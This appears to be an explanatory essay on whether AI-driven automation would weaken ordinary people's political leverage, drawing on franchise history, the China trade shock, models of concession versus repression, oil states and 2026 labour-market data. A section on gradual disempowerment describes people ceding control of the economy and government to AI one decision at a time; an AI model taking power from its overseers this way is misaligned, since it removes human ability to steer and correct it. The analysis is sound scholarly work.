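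### Why the vote came so late

Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832. In August 1819, after weavers' pay had more than halved, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed about 15 people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

Farm labourers had more effect, but others benefited. In the "Captain Swing" riots, which began in 1830, they smashed the threshing machines that had taken over their winter work. The government transported hundreds of the rioters to Australia. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) found more riots in places with more machines. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that pro-reform candidates did better in the 1831 election in places near the riots. The Reform Act of 1832 followed, but it gave the vote mainly to middle-class men.

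From 1838 the Chartists campaigned for all men to have the vote. Their 1842 petition had more than 3 million signatures, but Parliament rejected it, along with their petitions of 1839 and 1848. A slump made 1842 a terrible year, but wages were already trending upward. In the series that Crafts uses, average real wages rose by 11% in the 1830s and 17% in the 1840s.

Many working men in towns got the vote in 1867, and many in the countryside in 1884, when wages were rising and the worst years were long past. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 81 in 1867. All men, and most women over 30, could vote from 1918.

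Poverty alone therefore can't explain the timing. By the 1860s many skilled workers had steady jobs and strong unions, and they could fill London's Hyde Park with demonstrators. The two main parties were also competing to pass a reform, and Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives accepted a much larger electorate than they had first proposed. Unions gained firmer legal protection in the 1870s, also in a growing economy. The 1918 law came after millions of men had fought in the First World War. Employers, parties or the army needed the workers who won these rights, but they hadn't needed the handloom weavers.

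### Computers and the value of judgement

*Will AI increase inequality as much as the last tech boom?* (Gordon and Murray, 2024) summarises an essay by the economist David Autor, who argues that cheap information steepened economic hierarchies, though some early enthusiasts for computers had expected it to flatten them. In his view, information is only an input to decisions, and the people who made the important decisions were mostly experts with degrees, so their judgement became more valuable as information became cheap.

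Suppose a legal opinion takes three hours of a clerk's research at $20 an hour and one hour of a lawyer's judgement, and sells for $160. The lawyer receives $100. Software then does the research for $10, and competition cuts the client's price to $130. The lawyer now receives $120 for the same hour, but the clerk has no work. This result depends on the software being unable to replace the lawyer's judgement, which AI might change.

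The data fit Autor's account reasonably well. He calculated in 2014 that the gap in yearly earnings between typical American men with a college degree and those with only a high-school diploma had roughly doubled since 1979, after inflation. Computers contributed to this, but so did weaker unions and slower growth in the supply of new graduates.

Optimists point out that computers didn't cause mass unemployment. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an article from Marc Andreessen's firm a16z, which invests in AI, says that spreadsheets eliminated about 1 million bookkeeping jobs in America but created about 1.5 million financial analyst jobs. It adds that travel agencies employ half as many people as in 2000, while the pay of those who remain has risen from 87% to 99% of the average. These totals are good evidence that work didn't run out, but they don't show how many of the bookkeepers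 became analysts or what happened to the travel agents who left.

Newcomers became more common among the richest Americans. Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh (2013) found that the proportion of people on the *Forbes* 400 list who had grown up rich fell from 60% in 1982 to 32% in 2011, while the proportion from poor families stayed at about 20%. Most of the newcomers came from families with some money, so access to the top widened much less than enthusiasts had imagined.

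Large firms gained too. Autor and four other economists found in 2020 that sales had become more concentrated in most American industries between 1982 and 2012. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15% to 30% in a typical retail industry, and from 38% to 43% in manufacturing. The labour share fell most in the industries that became most concentrated, largely because sales shifted towards firms that spent less of their revenue on wages.

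Software may be part of the reason. A stock-control system costs about as much to write for 5,000 shops as for one, so a chain pays far less per shop than a family business. James Bessen (2020) found that concentration rose more in industries that invested heavily in their own software. But Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021) found that local concentration had often fallen while national concentration rose. When a national chain opens a branch in a town with one grocer, shoppers have more choice as long as the grocer stays open. Computers didn't make large firms less powerful as a group, but they did bring new firms to the top, including Amazon and Google, which were founded in the 1990s.

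### American towns after the China shock

Imports from China aren't a technology, but they caused the best-measured sudden loss of jobs in recent history. Chinese exports grew quickly in the 1990s and even faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and calculated how exposed each one was:

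Exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) · (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

ΔMⱼ is the increase in Chinese imports in industry j. Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in that industry in area i, Lⱼ is the number in that industry nationwide, and Lᵢ is the total number of workers in the area. If furniture imports rise by $1 billion, a town with 2% of the country's furniture workers is assigned $20 million. If the town has 10,000 workers, its exposure is $2,000 per worker.

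Imports might also rise because Americans want more furniture, which would confuse the results. The economists therefore used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict its exports to the United States. The prediction should mostly reflect changes in China.

Each extra $1,000 of exposure per worker reduced the share of working-age adults in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points, so the furniture town would lose 1.2 points. Wages also fell outside manufacturing, and more people claimed disability benefits. Government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. In a later study, the three economists and two others estimated that 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs were lost in total between 1999 and 2011.

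Few people moved to places with more work, although standard economic models predicted that they would. Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported in 2021 that employment rates and incomes in the exposed areas were still depressed almost a decade after the surge in imports levelled off around 2010. Population fell noticeably only among immigrants and younger adults. An earlier study of individual careers found that well-paid workers tended to move to other employers with little loss, while low-paid workers lost much more and often went from one threatened factory to another.

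Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues (2025) found that the number of jobs in these places had more than recovered by 2019, but mostly because different people had found work in services such as health care and retail. Many of them had been children when the factories closed, and others were immigrants. The former factory workers mostly didn't share in the recovery.

Unlike the weavers, these workers could vote. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi (2020) found that exposed areas moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections. In congressional elections, exposed districts with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where most people weren't white became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) found that British regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more strongly to leave the European Union.

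In 2018 the American government put high tariffs on Chinese goods. Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson (2024) found that the tariffs hadn't raised employment in the industries they protected by 2019, and that China's retaliation had reduced employment in farming. Support for President Trump still grew in the areas with the most protected industries. Displaced workers had helped to change trade policy within two decades, far sooner than the weavers could have hoped, but they gained no more control over whether a factory stayed open. Economists have measured the China shock's effects on owners much less thoroughly, so it is weak evidence either way about whether disruption replaces incumbents.

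## What leverage do people keep if their labour is no longer needed?

American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports could still vote, and most other Americans still had jobs, paid taxes on their wages and could go on strike. If AI did most of the work, nearly everyone would be in the former factory workers' position, able to vote but with little that governments or employers needed. Whether the vote would be enough depends partly on why powerful people have shared power in the past.

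### Why rulers have needed ordinary people

Governments have relied on their people for labour, taxes and soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that this reliance pushed states towards public schooling and wider political rights. Industrial economies needed educated workers, and mass armies needed motivated recruits. The political scientist Margaret Levi argues that governments also depend on most people paying their taxes without constant coercion. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

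People gain leverage when they can withhold something valuable without being punished for it. Being useful isn't enough by itself. Estonian landlords needed their surviving serfs more than ever after the plague, and responded by demanding more work from them. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than 90% of the workforce, but they can't vote or form unions, and those who cause trouble risk deportation.

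### Why elites gave away the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that 19th-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them because the elites feared revolution and couldn't make a believable promise to share their wealth in any other way.

In their model, a rich minority controls the government. The poor majority could seize the property of the rich, but in most years a revolt would do the poor more harm than good. Occasionally something like a slump or a lost war makes revolt a realistic option. The rich can then offer payments, but they will have no reason to continue them once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. If the rich extend the vote instead, the poor majority sets taxes every year, even when there is no threat of revolt.

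Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year. Taxing the rich would add 5, and a revolution would leave the person with 12 a year after all the damage. When people weigh up their options, this year counts for a tenth of the total and all later years together count for nine-tenths. Revolt is possible now and will be possible in a fraction *q* of later years. If the elite pays only when it is in danger, the average yearly value of its offer is:

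10 + 5 × (0.1 + 0.9*q*)

If revolt will be possible in one later year out of ten, the payments are worth 10.95. That is less than the 12 from revolution, so they won't prevent a revolt, but the vote will, because it is worth 15 every year. If revolt will be possible in half of all later years, the payments are worth 12.75, and the elite can keep the peace without giving up power. In this example, payments become enough when revolt will be possible in one later year out of three.

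A constant threat of revolution may therefore bring welfare payments instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built an early welfare state while its parliament still couldn't appoint ministers. Full democracy came only in 1919, after military defeat and the threat of revolution. By the same reasoning, a population that could always threaten the owners of AI might receive a generous basic income but have no say over how it worked.

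Britain fits the model fairly well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The Reform Act that followed increased the electorate to only 813,000 and left out about 23 million people. Acemoglu and Robinson link the much larger reform of 1867 to a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. They accept that changing values, middle-class pressure and rivalry within the elite also contributed. Rivalry between the two main parties was particularly important in 1867.

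Aidt's *Workers of the world, unite!* tests the theory that fear of revolt leads governments to extend voting rights, using evidence from European countries between 1820 and 1938. A revolution in a neighbouring country can alarm a government even if conditions at home haven't changed, which helps to separate fear of revolt from other causes of reform. The results are consistent with the theory, and there is also some evidence that war led to wider voting rights.

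High inequality gives the poor more to gain from revolt, but it also gives the rich more to lose from a wider vote. British MPs seem to have become more willing to extend the vote as inequality declined. If AI made inequality much worse, the rich might fear revolt more yet also resist sharing power more strongly.

The model also assumes that no one can take the vote back. In France, new restrictions took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after a revolution introduced broad male suffrage. From 1890, Southern US states took it from most Black voters. Extending the vote is a more reliable promise than a temporary payment, but people may still need other leverage to defend it.

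### A worked example: when rulers concede

A simpler calculation shows how automation could change a ruler's decision. The numbers are invented. Rulers concede if:

*C* < *S* + *p* × *L*

*C* is what the concession would cost those who could grant it, *S* is what strikes would cost them if they refused, *p* is the chance of a successful revolt, and *L* is what they would lose in such a revolt. We assume that a concession ends both the strikes and the danger of revolt.

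| Situation | Cost of conceding | Expected cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy needs workers | 25 | 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30 | Concede |
| Machines can replace strikers | 25 | 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12 | Refuse |
| Joblessness also makes revolt likelier | 25 | 2 + 0.3 × 100 = 32 | Concede |

In the second row, workers have lost almost all their power to strike, and a 10% chance of revolt is too low to make rulers concede. Rulers would concede again only if that chance rose above 23%. Much of the disagreement about AI and political power is therefore about whether a population without jobs could still revolt.

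Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that revolution is a greater threat when people have less to lose by attempting it, as in a recession. Unemployed people have no wages to lose, but they can also be harder to organise because they no longer meet at work or pay union dues. East Germans who lost their jobs after 1990 took less interest in politics for decades. AI could raise or lower *p*, and better surveillance would tend to lower it.

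Automation would weaken some workers' strikes more than others. If machines did 95% of the work but couldn't run without electricians, the electricians could stop almost everything by striking. They would have more leverage than most workers have today, but they might use it to raise their own pay instead of helping everyone else. This kind of leverage would disperse power only if the essential workers had a reason to bargain for the rest of the population.

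### When repression is cheaper

Rulers can also spend money on using force to prevent revolt. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that serves the owners of capital and chooses between paying workers and repressing them.

Workers in this model decide separately whether to join a revolt, without knowing exactly how many people it would take to succeed. If it succeeds, they take the income from capital. If it fails, those who joined lose their wages. The chance that the regime survives, when the state neither pays nor represses workers, is:

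*P* = (1/β) × (labour share / capital share)

Here β measures how much workers would gain from a successful revolt, relative to income from capital. If β is 2 and labour receives 60% of national income, the regime has a 75% chance of surviving. If automation reduces the labour share to 50%, that chance falls to 50%.

Individual firms ignore this danger because each one gains from automating and adds little to the total risk. Owners as a group would prefer less automation, and rulers have sometimes blocked machines for similar reasons. Elizabeth I refused to support the inventor of a knitting machine because it would deprive her subjects of work.

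Payments let owners automate more without provoking a revolt, but the payments have to grow as workers' share of income falls. Repression costs a fixed fraction of output, however much the economy automates. In the worked example, suppose rulers can spend 25 on repression to cut the chance of revolt to 0.02. Strike losses of 2 and an expected loss of 2 from revolt bring the total cost to 29, so rulers still prefer a concession that costs 25. But if further automation means that workers will accept nothing less than 40, repression becomes the cheapest choice.

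Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that as capital accumulates, owners eventually choose repression unless it is very expensive or the threat of revolt is so weak that workers can be bought off cheaply. In their numerical example, paying workers would in the long run leave owners with half of output and a 38% chance of losing everything in each period. Repression consumes 65% of output, leaving owners with 35%, but reduces the chance of losing it to 5%. Owners choose repression because, allowing for these risks, they can expect about 33% of output if they repress and 31% if they pay.

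The same reasoning applies to a democracy. With those numbers, owners would eventually gain from a coup if voters could tax them at more than about 67%. If AI surveillance reduced the cost of repression to 20% of output, that threshold would fall to 24%. People who want to protect democracy therefore have good reason to keep repression expensive.

These results depend on owners acting together. In a coup, each owner would prefer that others take the risk, a problem Mancur Olson described for lobbies. Owners could also lobby for lower taxes, which would make a coup less attractive but still leave voters with less control. A rival model by Roy and Saha, in which workers vote on automation as well as taxes, predicts either full automation with redistribution or moderate automation without it.

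The Mexican government repressed miners who feared that machines would replace them, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. But the United States badly needed coal in those years and couldn't get it without miners, so the American strikes don't show that a government would be as generous to workers it could replace.

### Oil wealth and autocracy

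Oil states are a partial test of what happens when a government's revenue doesn't depend on most people's work. A small workforce can produce oil worth billions of dollars, so rulers can pay soldiers and officials without taxing the public heavily. Researchers use the term "resource curse" for the harm that natural wealth can do to a country's economy or government.

Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, find no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the weakening of democracy. In the published version (2011), they object that earlier studies mostly compared different countries over short periods. A badly governed country might depend on oil because it never developed other industries,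 in which case the dependence would be a result of bad government. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, with data going back to 1800.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries capturing oil profits in the 1970s that had previously gone to foreign companies. Their explanation fits both sets of results, although its evidence for an oil curse comes from a much shorter period.

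The political effect of AI profits may depend on who receives them. A government that taxed AI successfully could become less dependent on its citizens. A government that failed to tax AI would still depend on workers' taxes, and would run short of money as wages fell. AI companies might then have more influence over it than voters did.

Rulers of oil-rich countries have treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept most of the money, and the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

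Eibl and Hertog find that credible threats of revolt led oil-rich autocrats to build welfare states. When Oman's sultan took power in 1970, he faced an armed rebellion in the south. He greatly improved people's lives but remained an absolute ruler. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's case in which rulers pay people instead of giving them the vote.

Norway used its oil wealth well and remained a democracy. Its government has saved more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, in a public fund. But Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press when it discovered oil, and the economist Steinar Holden doubts that other countries could easily copy it. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) find that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

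This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway never stopped needing its workers. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians run the country's hospitals, schools and army. Norway's experience is good evidence that strong institutions can manage a huge windfall, but weaker evidence that they would survive if most people had no economic role.

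### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could create a stronger version of the resource curse. In their view, governments and companies invest in people because productive people generate taxes and profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power. If AI earned the money, a government would get much less back from educating its citizens, and companies would have little reason to compete for employees. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

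They expect it to be worse than the oil version. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and officials. Neither limit applies to AI. They also doubt that threats of revolt would keep working as they did in Oman, because surveillance and cheap armed drones could help a government find and defeat its opponents. A ruler who had made concessions could also withdraw them later.

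Competition between countries could add to the pressure. If one country taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income, a rival might spend the same money on data centres and weapons. Drago and Laine compare this with the ancient change from bronze to iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, but iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. The comparison suggests that people's influence depends partly on whether the strongest armies need many of them.

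Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift away from taxes on people's earnings and towards revenue from AI companies. But this would be an ambiguous sign, because a government that wanted to share AI's profits would also have to tax them.

The theory also doesn't easily explain why democracies spend so much on people who no longer work. Pensioners rarely repay what a government spends on them, but few politicians dare to cut their pensions. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argued that the American state pension helped make older people unusually active in politics by giving them the time and money to take part and a benefit to defend. A generous basic income might do the same for people who lost their jobs to AI.

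Pensioners show that people can keep a great deal of political influence after employers stop needing them, as long as elections decide who governs. The comparison with workers displaced by AI is imperfect, because pensioners can argue that they earned their pensions, most working voters expect to retire one day, and the taxpayers who support pensioners still have jobs.

### How votes could come to matter less

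Kulveit and colleagues agree that people might keep the vote, but expect it to become less effective. They distinguish between deliberate ways of influencing society, such as voting or boycotting a company, and the influence people have because institutions can't run without them. A government that ignores its voters may still have to keep them healthy enough to work and content enough to pay taxes. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, that influence would fade, and people would have to rely on deliberate methods such as voting.

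Voters might lose influence if politicians asked AI systems what the law is, what it should be and how to carry it out, until the work of government was too complex for voters or even politicians to check. Consumers would also lose influence. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, but people pay for much of it with their wages. If they lost that income, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

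Drago and Laine mostly fear that a small group of people will gain control of everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think that small group could lose control too. A chief executive who insisted on checking every AI decision might lose business to a rival who didn't, and a general might face the same choice. People would hand over power one decision at a time, without any AI system having to seize it. In the mildest outcome, people stay rich but can't steer the economy. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food because machines can put the same resources to more profitable use.

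Gradual disempowerment depends on AI continuing to improve at nearly every kind of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of it assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI kept failing at some essential jobs, the people who did them would keep some of their leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy, the state and culture could weaken one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people could spend the money on lobbying against limits on automation. Bell and Korinek describe a similar loop between inequality and weakened democracy, and write in the abstract of their original article, *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), that it could have multiplier effects.

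The total rise in inequality depends heavily on how large a further increase each increase causes. Suppose AI raises the Gini index by 0.02, and each increase weakens democracy enough to cause another half as large. The total rise is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 and so on, or 0.04. If each further increase is 90% as large as the one before, the total is 0.20. Nobody has measured this fraction for AI. Democracies also sometimes respond to inequality by reducing it, as the United States did in the 1930s.

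To limit inequality, Bell and Korinek propose stronger unions, especially in white-collar jobs, and an end to tax rules that favour machines over employees. To protect democracy, they suggest public funding of election campaigns and letting citizens decide how to spend part of public budgets. Unions would have less to bargain with if employers no longer needed their members, so the political reforms are likely to last longer than the workplace ones. Carvalho, an economist at the University of Oxford, also thinks political institutions must adapt, and warns that without suitable policies inequality could exceed anything seen so far.

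### Soldiers, officials and citizens with AI

An election result takes effect only if officials carry it out and soldiers don't overturn it. Officials and soldiers have often refused to act against the public. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but some of the troops they relied on wouldn't attack the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) studied campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They think this is partly because peaceful crowds can more easily win over soldiers and police.

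This protection could outlast most people's jobs, since a country might automate its offices long before its army. It would disappear if a few leaders could command drones, surveillance systems and automated offices without anyone else's agreement. A law requiring many people to approve the use of force would preserve some of the protection, but only if leaders couldn't bypass the law. Designers could also build AI systems to refuse illegal orders, although whoever controlled the systems' training might be able to remove that restriction.

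AI could help citizens as well as governments. A small campaign group can use it to translate leaflets, read long planning documents or prepare a legal challenge that it couldn't otherwise afford. But Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Governments also have more money and data than their opponents, and can restrict the tools their opponents use.

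Better organisation is most useful to people who can still block something. The Chartists organised on a huge scale without AI, and Parliament still rejected their demands. People without jobs could still block data centres through local councils, if councils kept the power to refuse planning permission. They could also challenge decisions in independent courts or vote out a government that ignored them. They could do all this even if no employer needed their work, but each option depends on a legal right that incumbents may try to remove.

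## Would job losses among professionals flatten the hierarchy?

Lawyers, engineers and managers who lost their jobs to AI would be better placed than most people to sue, lobby or organise a party. If Karp is right, they would also lose income relative to electricians and mechanics. Both ideas assume that AI takes work mainly from people near the top. American evidence up to December 2026 suggests AI has mostly affected people trying to start office careers.

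### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

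The fall of 700,000 is firmer evidence than the gap of 1.5 million, which depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The working-age population has also stopped growing, according to a presentation by the institute's economist Gad Levanon (2026, in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*), so the old trend may overstate how many jobs to expect.

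Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services employ most office workers and produce more than 40% of American output. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) describes these industries as growing while their employment falls. They therefore have more income per job, which can go to the remaining staff, the owners or, through lower prices, the customers.

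Many white-collar jobs, such as payroll clerk, are also far from the top of the hierarchy. *Workforce in motion*, a forecast for the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. It projects that more than 70% of the declining employment will be in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, mainly in office support, sales and transport. About 60% of the growing employment could be in the best-paid 40%, including management. If the forecast is right, automation will hit the lower half of the hierarchy harder than the upper half.

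### Why counts of AI layoffs are unreliable

The most quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026). In the same months of 2025, they blamed it for about 55,000, or 4.5%.

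The percentage rose partly because other cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts at 692,510 for the first 11 months of 2026, down 41% from a year earlier. Government cuts fell by 92%.

Companies also have a reason to blame layoffs on AI, since automating makes them look modern, while admitting that they hired too many people makes them look badly run. Fortune (2026) reported that the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story".

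The monthly figures vary too much to track a steadily improving technology. AI-related cuts rose from fewer than 1,400 in October to 20,992 in November, and one company may account for much of the increase. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, announced in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of the Ohio cuts were at Procter & Gamble, the November count includes several years of future cuts.

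The count can also be too low, because a company that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. If AI mostly reduces hiring, as the Burning Glass researchers suspect, the count will miss most of its effect.

### New graduates and experienced staff

Payroll records are better evidence because they don't depend on what employers say. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers had widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025, and it came mainly from less hiring rather than more departures.

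Young people's employment fell most in occupations where AI mainly does tasks in place of people. Where it mainly helps people do their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This fits Autor's account of how computers made expert judgement more valuable by making information easier to get.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as early warning signs, not proof that AI caused the decline. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

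*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses survey data from June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. Their unemployment rate didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed makes the rate nearly 2 percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

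Both studies could be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is not higher. Remote work may also be part of the explanation, since it makes beginners harder to train. McKinsey Quarterly cites an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that remote work accounts for much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

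The evidence on pay doesn't suggest that AI is hurting top earners either. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It estimates that after 2023 real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most. Growth fell by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and by 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners. The paper found no effect on employment, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an effect on employment but not on base pay. Economists don't yet agree on how AI is affecting workers, but neither study finds that established, well-paid people have lost much.

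### Have manual workers gained on professionals?

Karp's prediction requires manual workers to gain economic power relative to professionals, not just a shortage of office jobs. Pay is the most direct measure of this, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes median pay by occupation.

| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $60,240 | $62,350 | +3.5% |
| Plumbers | $60,090 | $62,970 | +4.8% |
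| Accountants | $78,000 | $81,680 | +4.7% |
| Software developers | $127,260 | $133,080 | +4.6% |
| Lawyers | $135,740 | $151,160 | +11.4% |

Consumer prices rose by about 7% over those two years, so of these five groups only lawyers gained in real terms. A typical lawyer earned 2.25 times as much as a typical electrician in 2022 and 2.42 times as much in 2024. The figures predate the capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and the bureau designed the survey to compare occupations rather than track pay over time. They can't rule out a later flattening, but they give no sign that it had begun by 2024.

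Karp's case is stronger on the availability of work. According to Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2026 that Americans without degrees had one of their best job markets in years. Levanon also described a shortage of blue-collar workers. But he listed immigration policy as a major influence on the labour market, and a country that admits fewer workers could have a shortage of roofers even without AI.

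A large fall in professional employment could end that shortage. Lawyers and programmers who lost their incomes would put off new kitchens, which would reduce demand for electricians and plumbers. Some would retrain and compete for the same jobs, though licensing would slow them down. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential. The trades would gain most if AI made professional services cheaper, giving customers more to spend on other things, without forcing too many professionals to look for new work.

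### People with high wages and large portfolios

How a professional fares after losing a job also depends on what they own. In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham predicted that salaried managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. In *The End of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) reply that managers did rise, but by becoming capitalists themselves. Milanović uses the term *homoploutia*, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth", for this pattern in which the same people have high incomes from both wages and capital.

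Milanović and Gilman count people who are in the top tenth for wages, capital income and total income. About 3% of Americans are in all three groups, compared with less than 1% of Mexicans. If high wages and high capital income were unrelated, about 1% of people would be in the top tenth for both, so the American overlap is roughly three times what chance would produce. In Mexico, well-paid doctors and lawyers rarely own enough to be among the top capitalists, and most of the rich don't work for wages.

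In the United States, the overlap between people with the highest wages and people with the highest capital incomes has grown since the early 1980s. Yonatan Berman and Milanović (2020) found that 17% of people in the top tenth for capital income were also in the top tenth for wages in 1985, and about 30% in 2018. They attributed about a fifth of the rise in American income inequality since 1986 to this change.

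Milanović and Gilman think AI is about to test this class, because it could completely rearrange the relationship between capital and labour. In a hypothetical example, two professionals each earn a salary of $200,000, but one owns $50,000 in shares and the other owns $4 million. The shares pay 5% a year. AI then halves both salaries, but raises income from shares by 60% and an electrician's pay by 10%.

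| | Shares owned | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | None | $60,000 | $66,000 |
| Professional with few assets | $50,000 | $202,500 | $104,000 |
| Professional with a large portfolio | $4 million | $400,000 | $420,000 |
| Full-time investor | $40 million | $2 million | $3.2 million |

The two professionals' average income falls from five times the electrician's to four times. The investor's rises from 33 times the electrician's to 48 times, and the Gini index for all four people rises from 0.57 to 0.64. Someone who looked only at salaries would see the hierarchy flattening, even though total incomes had become more unequal.

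In this example, a professional needs more than about $3.3 million in shares to come out ahead. In 2022 an American family needed a net worth of a little under $2 million, including its home, to be in the wealthiest tenth. Many people with both high salaries and substantial wealth would therefore lose income, though they could afford to wait for a good job while the other professional took whatever was available. The result also depends on profits rising and on what people own. A law partner whose main asset is a stake in the firm could lose both salary and capital.

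High salaries have also been a way into the owning class for people who inherited little. Someone who saves $40,000 a year at a 5% return needs about 37 years to build a $4 million portfolio, while someone who saves $5,000 a year needs about 76. If AI cut professional pay, fewer people would build such portfolios from their salaries, so the same losses that narrowed the gap between lawyers and electricians could entrench the families already at the very top.

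### Turchin's theory of surplus elites

Peter Turchin expects professionals' losses to threaten the political order. He argues that falling living standards make ordinary people discontented but don't produce a revolution without leaders. Those leaders emerge through what he calls elite overproduction, when a society trains more people for high positions than it has positions. Some of those who miss out become a "counter-elite" and organise popular anger against the government.

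In an essay written soon after ChatGPT's release, Turchin singled out American law graduates. The country had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of reported starting salaries were near $190,000 and half near $60,000, with very few in between, and many graduates in the lower group owed $160,000 or more. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. Without a political response, he expected AI to cause a huge destabilising shock over about a decade, and wrote that such situations usually end in "a revolution or a civil war, or both".

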